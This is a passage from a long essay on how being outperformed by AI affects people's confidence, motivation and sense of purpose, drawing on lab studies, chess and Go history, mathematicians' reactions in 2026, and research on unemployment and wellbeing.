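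The same low opinion of machines raised people's confidence in their jokes and poems. As people come to think more highly of AI, they may lose that extra confidence, but having an AI manager should also become less embarrassing. Working for a system known to run a hospital well might even carry some prestige. So the harms found in these studies may not all grow as AI improves.

### When AI does part of the work

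Even when people aren't competing with AI, handing it part of a task can make the rest mean less to them. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested this with personal goals. In early 2026, 470 American adults wrote a reflection on the past year. Half of them then wrote three goals for themselves. The other half typed out, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had drafted from their reflections.

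By the usual standards, such as being specific and measurable, the AI's goals were much better than the ones people wrote themselves, scoring 4.7 out of 5 compared with 3.7. But people felt much less ownership of the AI's goals, rating it 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.2 for their own. They were also less committed to the AI's goals and less confident of achieving them. Among the 332 participants who returned two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals.

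The missing sense of ownership statistically accounted for most or all of the loss of motivation. This lack of ownership was greatest among people with little confidence in their abilities, whom Chi and colleagues consider most likely to ask AI for help. It had not faded after two weeks, when the AI group's ownership score was still 4.2.

This may have little to do with machines. People might not have felt that they owned the goals if a career adviser had written them and they couldn't edit them. Most people who use AI can also edit what it suggests. Chi and colleagues cite another study in which chatbots helped people write goals instead of writing the goals for them. The goals improved, but people did not become more committed to them. In a third study, people made more progress over two weeks with an AI coach than with no support, but no more than with a written questionnaire. So AI can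 help people pursue what they want, provided they do enough of the thinking to feel that the goal is theirs.

Carson and colleagues found a similar loss in creative work. They asked 201 Americans and then 250 Britons to recall one work they made alone and one they made with AI, and to rate how they felt while making each. The Americans rated their sense of being true to themselves at 6.1 out of 7 for the work they made alone and 5.0 for the AI-assisted work. Positive feelings such as pride and inspiration fell from 5.5 to 4.6, and the wish to do the work for its own sake fell from 4.9 to 4.1. The British results were very similar. People also felt more guilt and shame about AI-assisted work, but the averages stayed near the bottom of the scale.

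The researchers randomised only the order in which people recalled the two works. People choose when to use AI, and they may use it for projects they care less about, which would produce much the same pattern. Writing and visual art were the most common choices in both cases, but writing includes both a poem for a friend and a product description. The statistical adjustments for effort reduce this problem a little but cannot remove it.

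People who enjoy painting more without AI can still paint without it, but knowing that AI could do the job may change how they feel about doing it themselves. Tran, Harper and Price (2026), in *Why Put in This Much Effort?*, interviewed 13 American engineering students in late 2025 about their programming assignments. Nearly all said they would rather learn through effort, and nearly all were tempted to let AI do the work. Some questioned whether their time was well spent, or whether the skill would be useful at all. Others coped by limiting their use of AI or by focusing on what they were learning. The students were few and all took the same required course, and they watched a video of AI writing code before answering, which may have prompted some of these doubts. They were also learning to program mostly as a means to something else. Someone who programs for fun would have less reason to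 care that a machine is faster.

Unfortunately, AI can also do work that people enjoy. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well. The workers associated creativity, happiness and freedom with the tasks that AI is more likely to perform or speed up, and personal relationships and emotional awareness with the tasks that AI is less likely to affect. This fits Imas's prediction that human work will shift towards teaching and care, but a translator who loves working out difficult sentences might not enjoy spending the day with other people instead.

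### How long do the reactions last?

These studies span eight years of rapid progress in AI, and most of them measured people's reactions within minutes.

| Study | When people took part | What the machine was | When people gave their ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfuss and colleagues | 2018 and 2019 | A robot arm that counted letters | After each two-minute round |
| Granulo and colleagues | 2019 or earlier | Mostly imagined robots and software | Mostly while imagining the scenario |
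| Jago and colleagues, last study | 2023 or earlier | A manager built on GPT-3 | After a short task |
| Reich and Teeny | June 2024 to February 2025 | Work with an AI label | Straight after seeing it |
| Chi and colleagues | Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Straight away and two weeks later |
| Carson and colleagues | Mid-2026 | AI tools that people already used | From memory |

None of these studies measured life satisfaction. Feeling 0.27 SD less competent at counting letters does not imply an equal fall in life satisfaction, and may not affect it. Each team used a different task and asked different questions, so comparing the results for the robot arm of 2018 with those for GPT-5.2 cannot show whether people have become more or less sensitive to being outdone.

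People's immediate reactions may overstate the lasting harm. Experiments force a comparison by showing people a machine's work and immediately asking how they measure up. In ordinary life, people can think about something else or compare themselves with a neighbour. Tesser's account also suggests that people will adapt by caring less about the skills at which machines beat them, much as few people now take pride in doing long division quickly.

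But a reaction that fades after one encounter could persist if people dealt every day with machines that outperform them, as pupils do with more able classmates. People who already doubt their abilities might be especially vulnerable, as they were in the study of AI-written goals. Only people whom machines overtook years ago, such as chess players, can show whether the reaction lasts.

Adapting may also do harm that questions about confidence would not reveal. A translator whose life has centred on translating for thirty years might protect their self-esteem by deciding that it never mattered much. They would feel better about the machine, but they would have given up one of the things that gave their life meaning.

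## What happened in chess, Go and mathematics after machines overtook people?

Chess players have lived with a superior machine since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go players have done so since 2016, and mathematicians since about the summer of 2026. Some people in each field had built their lives around the skill in which machines overtook them, so these fields are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on how people react over time outside the laboratory. But there are no control groups, and there seem to be no surveys of players' life satisfaction before and after. The records mostly show whether people kept playing, watching and paying, which is only a rough guide to whether they still found the activity worthwhile.

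### Chess since Deep Blue

Chess has grown enormously since Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which suggests that people didn't care about it mainly as a search for the best move. Chess.com, the largest chess website, opened in 2007, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and reached 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts belong to people who tried a few games and left, and there is no comparable figure for 1997, when few people played online. The audience has grown too. Levy Rozman, an American who explains games on YouTube, has more than five million subscribers, although well over a thousand people, and any phone, can play better than he does. Few people watch the championships between chess programs, where the standard of play is far higher.

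World championship prize money, by contrast, has fallen in real terms. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990. The fund was $2 million in 2000, €1 million in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2024, when Gukesh Dommaraju beat Ding Liren. American prices more than doubled between 1990 and 2024, so the 2024 fund was worth about a third as much as the 1990 fund. Deep Blue may not be the reason. The 1990 match followed decades of Cold War interest in chess, and Kasparov split the championship in 1993 by breaking with the international federation, four years before he lost to the computer.

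Stronger computers also may not be the reason for the growth. Internet access became cheap, the lockdowns of 2020 kept people at home, and 62 million households watched Netflix's chess drama *The Queen's Gambit* in its first four weeks. All of this could have happened if computers had stayed weak at chess. Machines may have helped a little, since anyone can now get expert analysis free. The game designer Frank Lantz, who follows chess casually, finds it much easier to watch with an on-screen bar showing the computer's estimate of who is ahead. The safest conclusion is that chess could still become more popular after machines surpassed people at it.

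Chess has stayed a contest between people partly because ordinary tournaments treat computer help as cheating and organisers search players for hidden devices. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move, the international federation lets them consult computers. Almost every top-level correspondence game now ends in a draw, and few of the new chess fans follow this form of the game, although instant online play would have made postal chess less attractive anyway.

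### Why Lee Sedol stopped

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Lee retired in 2019 and later said that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that "my entire world was collapsing". According to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*, he had regarded Go as an art form and an extension of his personality, and saw himself as forever second-best to a machine.

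Lee could still have won titles against people, but he seems to have lost the feeling that a great player discovers something. In Asia Economy's *Lee Sedol*, he said that he no longer enjoyed playing, and that much of the awe people once felt for creativity and originality had disappeared since AI arrived.

Lee Sedol's retirement alone is weak evidence. He was 36, which is old for a top Go player, and he had been in a long dispute with the Korean players' association. But AI was among his reasons from the start. In November 2019 he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Kim reports in *Lee Sedol* that he said on television the following year that AlphaGo had influenced his decision.

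Even so, Lee Sedol has not been consistently gloomy. According to a forum summary, *Google's recent interview with the legendary Lee Sedol 8 years after AlphaGo*, he finds professional Go less enjoyable than before AI but amateur Go more enjoyable, mostly because everyone can now get strong training. In July 2026 he told business leaders that conviction, philosophy and narrative belong only to humans, as Jo (2026) reports in *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*.

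### Better Go, or just more like the machine's?

If Lee was right that AI has made Go less original, professionals should now mostly copy the machine. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human, to score each move by the player's chance of winning after it, relative to the chance after the best move KataGo could find. They also recorded how early each game reached its "novel move", the first move that made it differ from every earlier game in their records.

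Professional Go players hardly improved in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then improved quickly, and their games began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier. Before 2016, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10 points.

Players could have produced these results by memorising the machine's moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for that. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had reached a position that nobody had played before. It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the machine's line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. So professionals seem to have learned something they can apply themselves.

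*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), by the competitive Go player TuesdayBornWhale, argues instead that the same data show AI has had only a minimal effect on human performance. The measure also has limits. A Go program was used to score the moves, so players who have learned to play in a program's style will tend to score well. The analysis also covers only the first 60 moves, whereas a professional game can last more than 200.

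There is some evidence that players learned more than openings. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, estimated how much the fate of each part of the board depended on what happened elsewhere. In a game with many such connections, one move can change several fights at once. Professional games became more connected, reaching a peak in 2016–2019, and have stayed highly connected since. But the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo cannot explain all of it. Professionals still make more errors as unresolved fights build up.

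Another complaint is that AI has made Go players' styles more alike. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals who train every day by reproducing AI's moves instead of developing a style of their own. Cerioli and colleagues cite research in which players converged on fewer patterns, and other work in which openings changed very quickly after AlphaGo and then settled down. This is compatible with the finding about novelty, because a whole profession can abandon its old openings in a few years and still end up playing similar new ones.

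Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in August 2026, disagrees that the game has become less creative. He says players learned from AI that they could break off almost any standard sequence early if the rest of the board called for it, so they now memorise principles more than long sequences. He worries mainly about weaker players, who used to review a lost game, guess what went wrong and try something else next time. Now many look up the machine's answer and treat Go as a test with an answer sheet, which Morse thinks is frustrating and takes away the exploration that makes the game fun.

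Ambitious players clearly have better access to expert analysis than they used to. Morse once relied on stronger players to check his ideas, and would probably have had to go to Asia to find enough of them. He points out that even Korea doesn't have enough top professionals to answer everyone's questions. Now he can test an idea at home with the Go program KataGo and see how many points it gains or loses. The same software has also made online cheating common.

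### A champion with a head start

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played KataGo in Seoul for a car and a large cash prize. He had a two-stone handicap, placing two stones before KataGo moved. Morse values this advantage at about 18 points. In casual games with the same handicap, another program, FineArt, beats professionals about 90% of the time.

Shin Jinseo lost the first game badly. KataGo's second stone was so unusual that he wanted to ask for a restart, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报). He won the next two games, finishing the last one 11.5 points ahead. He gave up only about seven points of his advantage over that whole game, which Morse calls absurdly good.

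The organisers had also restricted KataGo. It had 20 seconds for each move and could not compute during its opponent's turn, while Shin Jinseo had five hours. Morse says some of KataGo's features for handicap games were also turned down. The result therefore does not mean that people are catching up with machines, though it shows that people can still create an exciting contest between very unequal players. The sponsors hope to repeat the match every year and make KataGo a little stronger each time. In *Customized Youth Employment Measures Are Urgent*, Koo (2026) admits to being practically a layman in Go but still found the match deeply moving.

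Machines have also changed what people admire in a player. Lee and Shin Jinseo both got their status from other people, but Lee was famous for a move that no machine predicted, while Shin is famous partly for playing like a machine and has a nickname that puns on the words for artificial intelligence. He spends more than ten hours a day with AI, and 37.5% of his moves match its first choice, compared with an average of 28.5%.

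### Has Go lost players?

The numbers are too poor to show how AlphaGo affected the number of Go players in South Korea. The country had 10 million players in the 1990s, according to industry sources in *Lee-AlphaGo match puts go under spotlight*, and *The shape of go in Korea* (2011) gives an official estimate of 7.7 million, so the decline started years before AlphaGo. The AlphaGo match at first drew people to the game. One Go server went from about 1,200 simultaneous users to over 1,600 within a day of the first news about AlphaGo, according to *Baduk in Korea?*, and the Go club at a university in Seoul received many more enquiries than usual.

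How long this lasted is less clear. Lee (2024) wrote in *8 years later* that Go became even more popular in Korea after the match, but he wrote this on the blog of Google, which owns DeepMind. The same year, Asia Economy's *Song Hye-kyo's Go, the Lingering Echo Amidst Swirling Pollen* complained of public neglect and a "zero won" budget for Go. Children still want to become professionals, and in December 2025 a nine-year-old became Korea's youngest professional, breaking a record that had stood for 63 years, according to Financial News' *‘9 Years, 6 Months’* (2025). The International Go Federation's *Go Population Survey* (2016) estimated that about 20 million people played Go worldwide just before the match with Lee. It relied on national associations' records or best guesses, so even a repeat of the survey could miss a substantial rise or fall.

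### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians had much less time to get used to the idea. In July 2026, days before their largest congress, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous 1939 claim about when one can reverse a system of polynomial equations, with a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet. ChatGPT had just solved two other major open problems. Howlett (2026) notes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that a few months earlier, any one of these results could have won a young mathematician a coveted job.

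On September 8, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of seven that carry a million-dollar prize, and a dispute over credit began immediately. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that AI has also translated the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that computers can check, and in October generated hundreds of manuscripts on important problems.

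Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes widespread grief, anger and confusion. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote that he did not expect ever again to "prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it". The translator faces almost exactly the same loss of being needed. Aaronson could still prove theorems, enjoy it and draw a professor's salary, but nobody would need his proofs because a machine could have supplied them.

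Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI company, spoke to about 150 students and staff at Berkeley. He said the students might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed, and the audience interrupted him with questions on every slide. Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student, had already written in July of "a profound spiritual crisis". According to Kasirzadeh, Hampshire fears that proving things by hand will become a quaint craft.

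Others are more hopeful. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, told the congress that AI had caused a crisis in mathematicians' values, but he expects the community to emerge stronger. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is also broadly optimistic, provided mathematicians redesign their institutions. The writer Logan Graves thinks the era of human mathematicians is ending, and that they will have to live first like priests and then like monks.

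These reactions come from people who chose to write essays or speak up at a meeting. Mathematicians who were pleased or indifferent are less likely to appear in magazines. The Berkeley students were also worried about their careers, so it is hard to tell how much of their anger was about purpose and how much was about money. Abundance would remove only the worry about money. Aaronson's remark is better evidence about purpose, because he was not writing about money.

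### Was understanding the product all along?

Some mathematicians deny that proving theorems was ever the point of their work. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the geometer Bill Thurston, who held that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, says one of his own best theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it must be true and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. He complains that mathematicians get no credit for definitions and that the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. On this view, AI could wreck the profession's system of rewards while barely affecting the understanding that mathematicians produce.

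Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician at the DeepMind Institute, draws a similar distinction. If mathematical progress means solving a list of famous problems, AI is finishing the list. If it is an open-ended activity whose direction depends on human purposes and experience, people still have to decide what they want to know.

Machines may also supply the understanding, which is a difficulty for both arguments. Bessis was writing in April, before the Jacobian and Navier–Stokes results. A system that can solve problems like these might soon choose better definitions than a professor, explain them more patiently and suggest more interesting questions.

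Even then, one kind of understanding would survive, because a machine can't understand an idea on a person's behalf, just as nobody can exercise for someone else. But Aaronson thinks he has lost something different. A mathematician who follows a machine's proof still gains an insight. The first person to find the idea used to give that insight to everyone. If AI finds the ideas, people can keep the pleasure of understanding them, but much less will depend on any one person's effort. Whether that is enough for a purposeful life is a philosophical question.

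Bessis doesn't seem to find the argument very comforting. He writes that in theory he should feel vindicated and happy, but that in practice he is also puzzled, worried and sad. His sadness is for a way of life he had already chosen to leave.

### When the abler newcomers were people

American mathematicians had faced a sudden influx of strong rivals before, when hundreds of Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, examines the consequences. The Soviets had worked in partial isolation and were concentrated in certain fields, such as differential equations, so Borjas and Doran could compare Americans in those fields with Americans in fields where Soviet researchers were scarce.

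American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with that of the Soviet newcomers published less than before. They became more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly cited paper. The newcomers' papers roughly replaced the lost American ones, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that they greatly increased the total number of papers. In a later study, the two economists found that mathematicians tended to leave the fields the Soviets had entered, much as people in laboratory studies draw away from someone who outperforms them.

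Many American mathematicians lost out, most likely because universities had a limited number of posts and journals a limited number of pages. This happened even though they were no worse at mathematics than before and their discipline had gained some brilliant mathematicians. Borjas and Doran measured careers and publications, not happiness, so we can only guess how people felt about it.

AI could be easier or harder on mathematicians than the arrival of Soviet mathematicians was in the 1990s. AI does not need professorships, so universities could keep every mathematician they now employ if someone were willing to pay. But Americans in the 1990s could move to a field with few newcomers, while AI is entering every field at once. AI is also adding a great deal to total output, which the Soviet mathematicians did not, and this makes it harder to argue that papers by people are still necessary.

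### Contests and contributions

One explanation that fits most of these cases is that machines do far less damage to contests than to work that people value for what it contributes. A chess title goes to the best human player, and a machine cannot win it unless the organisers let machines enter. Viewers want to know which of two people will win, even when a computer could beat both. In a science, people are rewarded partly for contributing something that others lack. Once a machine has proved a theorem, a human who proves it again adds little.

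Correspondence chess supports the explanation, since it is the same game with machines allowed. Lee Sedol's decision to quit is consistent with it too, even though he could still win. To him, Go was both a contest and an art in which the best players showed everyone else what was possible, and AlphaGo made that contribution redundant. An amateur who just wants a close game has lost no such role, which may be why Lee thinks AI has been better for amateurs than for professionals.

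Mathematics is a mixed case too. Mathematicians compete for jobs, prizes and the honour of being first, and American mathematicians suffered in that competition in the 1990s even though the world still needed human mathematicians. AI threatens both their place in the competition and the need for their work. They could preserve some of the competition by excluding machines, as school mathematics olympiads can, but a prize for the best unaided proof of a known theorem would be a different sort of honour from solving an open problem.

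A simpler possible explanation is that Go players have had more time to adjust. The Chinese champion Ke Jie wept after losing his last game to AlphaGo in 2017. Go players may have felt then much as mathematicians do now, and in nine years mathematicians may be just as reconciled to AI as Go players are today. Go is also calmer partly because its players have changed. Lee retired, and people like Morse, who took up the game after Lee's defeat, never knew it as something humans did best. If most mathematicians in 2035, including those already working today, are content even though nobody needs their theorems, the distinction between contests and contributions will turn out to matter less than it seems to now.

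### Which work is like chess?

Sport, quiz shows, computer games and music competitions are the obvious parallels to chess and Go. Live performance is fairly close, since audiences often come to see a particular person. Most paid work is different. A patient wants the tumour removed, and a surgeon's pride usually comes from removing it, not from being the best human at the operation. The same is true of engineers, programmers, accountants and translators. Teachers and nurses are somewhere in between, because they provide both a result that a machine might deliver better and the attention of another person.

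So the success of chess is weak evidence about how a surgeon would feel after the transition, and better evidence about what people might do with their free time. Online chess sites pair players of similar strength, so nearly everyone, including weak players, wins about half their games. Millions of people can have regular small victories in contests organised this way without being needed, but only a few can get fame or a good living from them.

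The people in these three fields are also unusual. Champions and research mathematicians chose their work young and made it central to who they are, so being overtaken probably hurts them more than it would someone who works mainly for the pay. But they also have more ways to recover than most people. Lee is now a special professor at a technical university, and Ono found a job at an AI company. After the transition, someone in their position would struggle much more to find another field where people still did the work better than machines.

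## Why does unemployment hurt more than the lost income explains?

Most adults build their lives around a job, even if few build them around one skill as Lee Sedol did. For almost a century, social scientists have studied what happens to people who lose their jobs. The best-known early study, published in 1933 by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes Marienthal, a village near Vienna that depended on a single textile factory. Most residents lost their jobs when the factory closed in the Great Depression.

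The villagers now had plenty of free time but did little with it. They borrowed fewer books from the library, even after it stopped charging for them. When the researchers timed people walking down the main street, the men walked more slowly than the women, who still had households to run. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman who longed to return to the factory, and not only for the wages. Shut up alone at home, she said, "one isn't really alive." In 1938 Lazarsfeld and a colleague reviewed over 100 studies of unemployment from those years. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) summarises them as showing that unemployed people lost their purpose, their confidence and the structure of their days, and became apathetic rather than politically radical.

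Jahoda later argued that the villagers had lost more than their wages. The manifest, or obvious, function of a job is to provide an income. Its latent functions, such as structured time and status, are benefits people usually don't notice. People can find each of these elsewhere, such as in a choir or a church, but few other institutions provide them all, and hardly any make people turn up when they don't feel like it. If Jahoda was right, unemployed people would be unhappy even on full pay, and the translator might be too.

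The Marienthal study can't show that unemployment hurts more than the lost income explains, because the villagers lost their wages as well as their work. They lived on meagre benefits, and poverty alone can make people listless.

### How large is the effect?

In 2009 the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser pooled 237 studies that compared employed and unemployed people at one point in time, and 87 that followed people over time. On average, unemployed people's mental health was 0.51 standard deviations worse. About 34% of them had psychological problems, compared with 16% of employed people. If life satisfaction differs by as many standard deviations, the gap in rich countries is about one point out of 10. Knabe and colleagues found a much larger gap of 2.5 points in Berlin and Magdeburg, perhaps because all the unemployed people they interviewed had been out of work for a long time.

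Part of any such gap may come from selection, since unhappy people may be more likely to lose a job and less likely to find one. Panel surveys reduce this problem by following the same people each year, so researchers can compare a person's satisfaction while unemployed and while employed. This keeps a gloomy temperament from distorting the result. But someone may also lose a job because they have just become depressed. Company closures help because everyone loses their job, whatever their state of mind. Sonja Kassenboehmer and John Haisken-DeNew used closures in Germany and still found that becoming unemployed made people less satisfied with their lives. Paul and Moser found some selection, but it was weak.

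Selection can also hide some of the harm. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found that people whose wellbeing fell most when they became unemployed were less likely to stay unemployed. The long-term unemployed are therefore disproportionately people whose wellbeing fell less.

The loss of work is hard to separate from the loss of pay. Researchers usually adjust for income and attribute any remaining gap in wellbeing to being out of work itself. But a person's income this year doesn't reflect the promotions and pension they have probably lost, or the fear of having to sell the house. Some of the harm attributed to losing work may therefore come from money that people expect to lose.

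### How much money would make up for it?

Suppose unemployment costs *d* points of life satisfaction beyond the effect of lost income:

satisfaction = a + b × ln(income) − d (if unemployed)

To make up for this, a person's income would have to multiply by a factor *m* for which b × ln(m) equals *d*. Solving for *m* gives the compensating income multiple:

m = e^(d/b)

If *d* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, *m* is e², or about 7.4. An unemployed person would then need about 7,400 euros a month to be as satisfied as someone whose job pays 1,000.

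Published estimates give a much wider range. Paul and Moser's figure translates into about one point, but this includes the effect of lost income. If unemployment halves someone's income, the lost income accounts for about 0.3 points at a *b* of 0.40, which leaves a *d* of 0.7. The table shows the multiple for both values of *d*, using the slopes that Oparina and colleagues estimated.

| b | Comparison it comes from | Multiple if d = 0.7 | Multiple if d = 1 |
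|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Countries | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.57 | Individuals worldwide, no adjustments | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.40 | Individuals in the same country, adjusted | 5.8 | 12 |
| 0.21 | Same person over time, highest estimate | 28 | 117 |
| 0.07 | Same person over time, lowest estimate | 22,000 | 1.6 million |

The result is so sensitive because *b* divides *d* in the exponent, so halving *b* squares the multiple. The panel surveys best suited to estimating *d* also give the smallest values of *b*. Errors in reported income make money look less important than it is, whereas people rarely misreport whether they have a job. Taking both numbers from the same panel can therefore produce an absurd sum, possibly only because the survey measured income badly.

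If *b* is 0.40, eight times the income would make up for a *d* of 0.7 but not for a *d* of 1. So the answer for the translator depends on figures nobody knows precisely, and on whether being out of work would hurt as much when everyone else is out of work too.

### The same money, with and without a job

A more direct way to separate the effects of a job from the effects of its pay is to give some people the job and others only the money. Hussam and colleagues did this in the winter of 2019–20 with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The refugees had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, and Bangladesh does not allow them to take formal jobs. They typically spent about eight waking hours a day on leisure, including naps and sitting idle.

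The economists randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps to three groups. Participants in 83 blocks got a part-time job for eight weeks. About three days a week, they walked round their block four times a day and recorded what 15 of their neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day and paid 450 taka ($5.30) a week, enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume. In 33 blocks, participants received 450 taka a week just for answering a five-minute survey. In the other 33, participants received 50 taka for the same survey.

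The table shows how much better the first two groups did than the third, in SDs.

| | Job | Cash only |
|---|---|---|
| Less depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Less stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Sense of control over one's life | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The job raised wellbeing by 0.21 on an index that combined these with two other measures. The cash raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically different from zero. People with the job also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, where a better score would be hard to fake to please the researchers. Hussam and colleagues report that after the eight weeks, 66% of the workers were willing to give up cash payments to keep working unpaid for a while.

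But cash raised life satisfaction almost as much as the job did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. So the trial doesn't show that being out of work lowered these refugees' life satisfaction by more than the lost pay explains. The job mainly helped with depression, stress and self-worth. Perhaps people who can barely afford food think mostly about money when they judge their lives. If so, the job might matter more to the satisfaction of people who are already comfortable.

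The trial also gives some clues about why the job helped, though Hussam and colleagues stress that they could not settle this. Workers who got a calendar of their working days in advance felt no better than the others, so knowing their schedule does not seem to have mattered. Working barely increased the number of conversations people had. The clearest difference was in how people ranked their own value to their family. Men tended to rank themselves higher when they had the job and lower when they only got the cash, while women tended to rank themselves slightly higher in both cases. Of Jahoda's latent functions, these results fit status best, and they also fit the idea that people want to be needed.

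The job lasted eight weeks and took less than eight hours a week. The refugees' alternative was enforced idleness in a camp, whereas the translator would be free to travel, study or start a theatre company. But Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organised a similar activity for themselves and had not, so people seem to value a task more when someone else wants it done.

### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

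In October 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a job to everyone in Marienthal and the surrounding municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. People could refuse without losing their benefits, but everyone offered a job accepted. Some worked for local employers, but most joined a new social enterprise that renovated furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. INET Oxford's *Universal Job Guarantee Boosts Wellbeing & Eliminates Long-Term Unemployment* (2023) describes a former canteen worker who took an office job at a funeral parlour. Her employer noticed that she could paint, and she now decorates urns as well.

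Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the programme, matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed everyone in February 2021, when many of the early starters had jobs and the others had only begun a training course. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early starters rated their wellbeing at 0.73 and the others at 0.58. On a questionnaire about financial strain and the latent functions of work, the scores were 0.68 and 0.57. The early starters felt more recognised by others. They also seemed to have a better sense of structured time, contact and shared purpose, but those differences were too small to rule out chance.

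Only 42 people answered the wellbeing questions, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. Symptoms of depression and anxiety hardly differed between the groups. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that another Austrian job guarantee had no measurable short-run effect on health.

The jobs also raised people's average income from 888 to 1,280 euros a month. In an earlier version of the paper, Kasy and Lehner acknowledged that they could not compare the participants with people who received the same amount without working, but they doubted that the extra money could explain such large effects. A rough calculation supports them. With a *b* of 0.40, the rise in income should add about 0.15 points to life satisfaction out of 10. If the wellbeing scale works in a similar way, the participants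 gained ten times as much. The version accepted for publication, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), gives a smaller rise in income of 102 euros a month, which would explain even less. Still, a steady wage may relieve poor people of worries that their current income doesn't reflect.

Kasy and Lehner surveyed participants again in 2022 and compared them with long-term unemployed people in similar towns. The benefits had mostly lasted, but fewer than a third of the people they contacted in those towns replied, so this comparison is less reliable than the randomized one.

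One result from 2021 suggests that idleness was not the whole problem. People still waiting for a job rated their social status as highly as those who had already started, and clearly higher than unemployed people in the other towns did. Those waiting had begun their training, so they were not completely idle, but they had not yet done any of the work. The promise of a job seems to have been enough to make them feel more respected.

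### Is the problem idleness or breaking a norm?

Most societies expect healthy adults below retirement age to have a job. Unemployed people may be unhappy because they break this norm rather than because their days are empty. The two explanations overlap, since status is one of Jahoda's latent functions, but they lead to different forecasts. If nobody could get a job, the norm would probably weaken, but people's days would be just as empty.

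If unemployment hurts partly because it breaks a social norm, it should hurt less where it is common. Clark tested this with seven years of a British panel survey, which included twelve questions about mental wellbeing. Unemployed people felt better when more people in their region were unemployed, or when their partner or others in their household were. The pattern was much stronger for men. In an earlier version of the paper, Clark reported that people with jobs, by contrast, often felt worse when those around them were out of work.

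Evidence from other places is mixed. According to *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany*, high regional unemployment made men less happy, but it affected unemployed men less than employed men. Women showed no such difference. Other analyses of German and Swiss surveys suggest that losing a job hurts just as much where unemployment is high. One difficulty is that high regional unemployment gives unemployed people company but also makes it harder for them to find work. Finding work would matter far less after the transition, when nobody would need a job to live well, so these studies may understate how much better people would feel if most others were also out of work.

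Even so, most people in all these regions had jobs, which is very different from a world where hardly anyone does. Contexts' *Unemployment and Well-Being* describes a study of 95 countries over almost 30 years, in which unemployed people were less satisfied than workers, students and pensioners. But how people adapted depended on their country's employment situation.

People have been unhappy even in places where hardly anyone had regular work. In Marienthal in the 1930s, most families had an unemployed breadwinner, but they still became apathetic. In the Rohingya camps, where few people could work legally, having a job still relieved depression. Both groups were very poor, and both had grown up expecting men to provide for their families. That expectation can evidently last for years after most people have lost the means to meet it.

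The refugees' experience doesn't fit a simple idleness explanation either. Those who had been most idle before the trial gained no more from the job than the others. If boredom had been the main problem, they should have gained the most.

### When unemployed people retire

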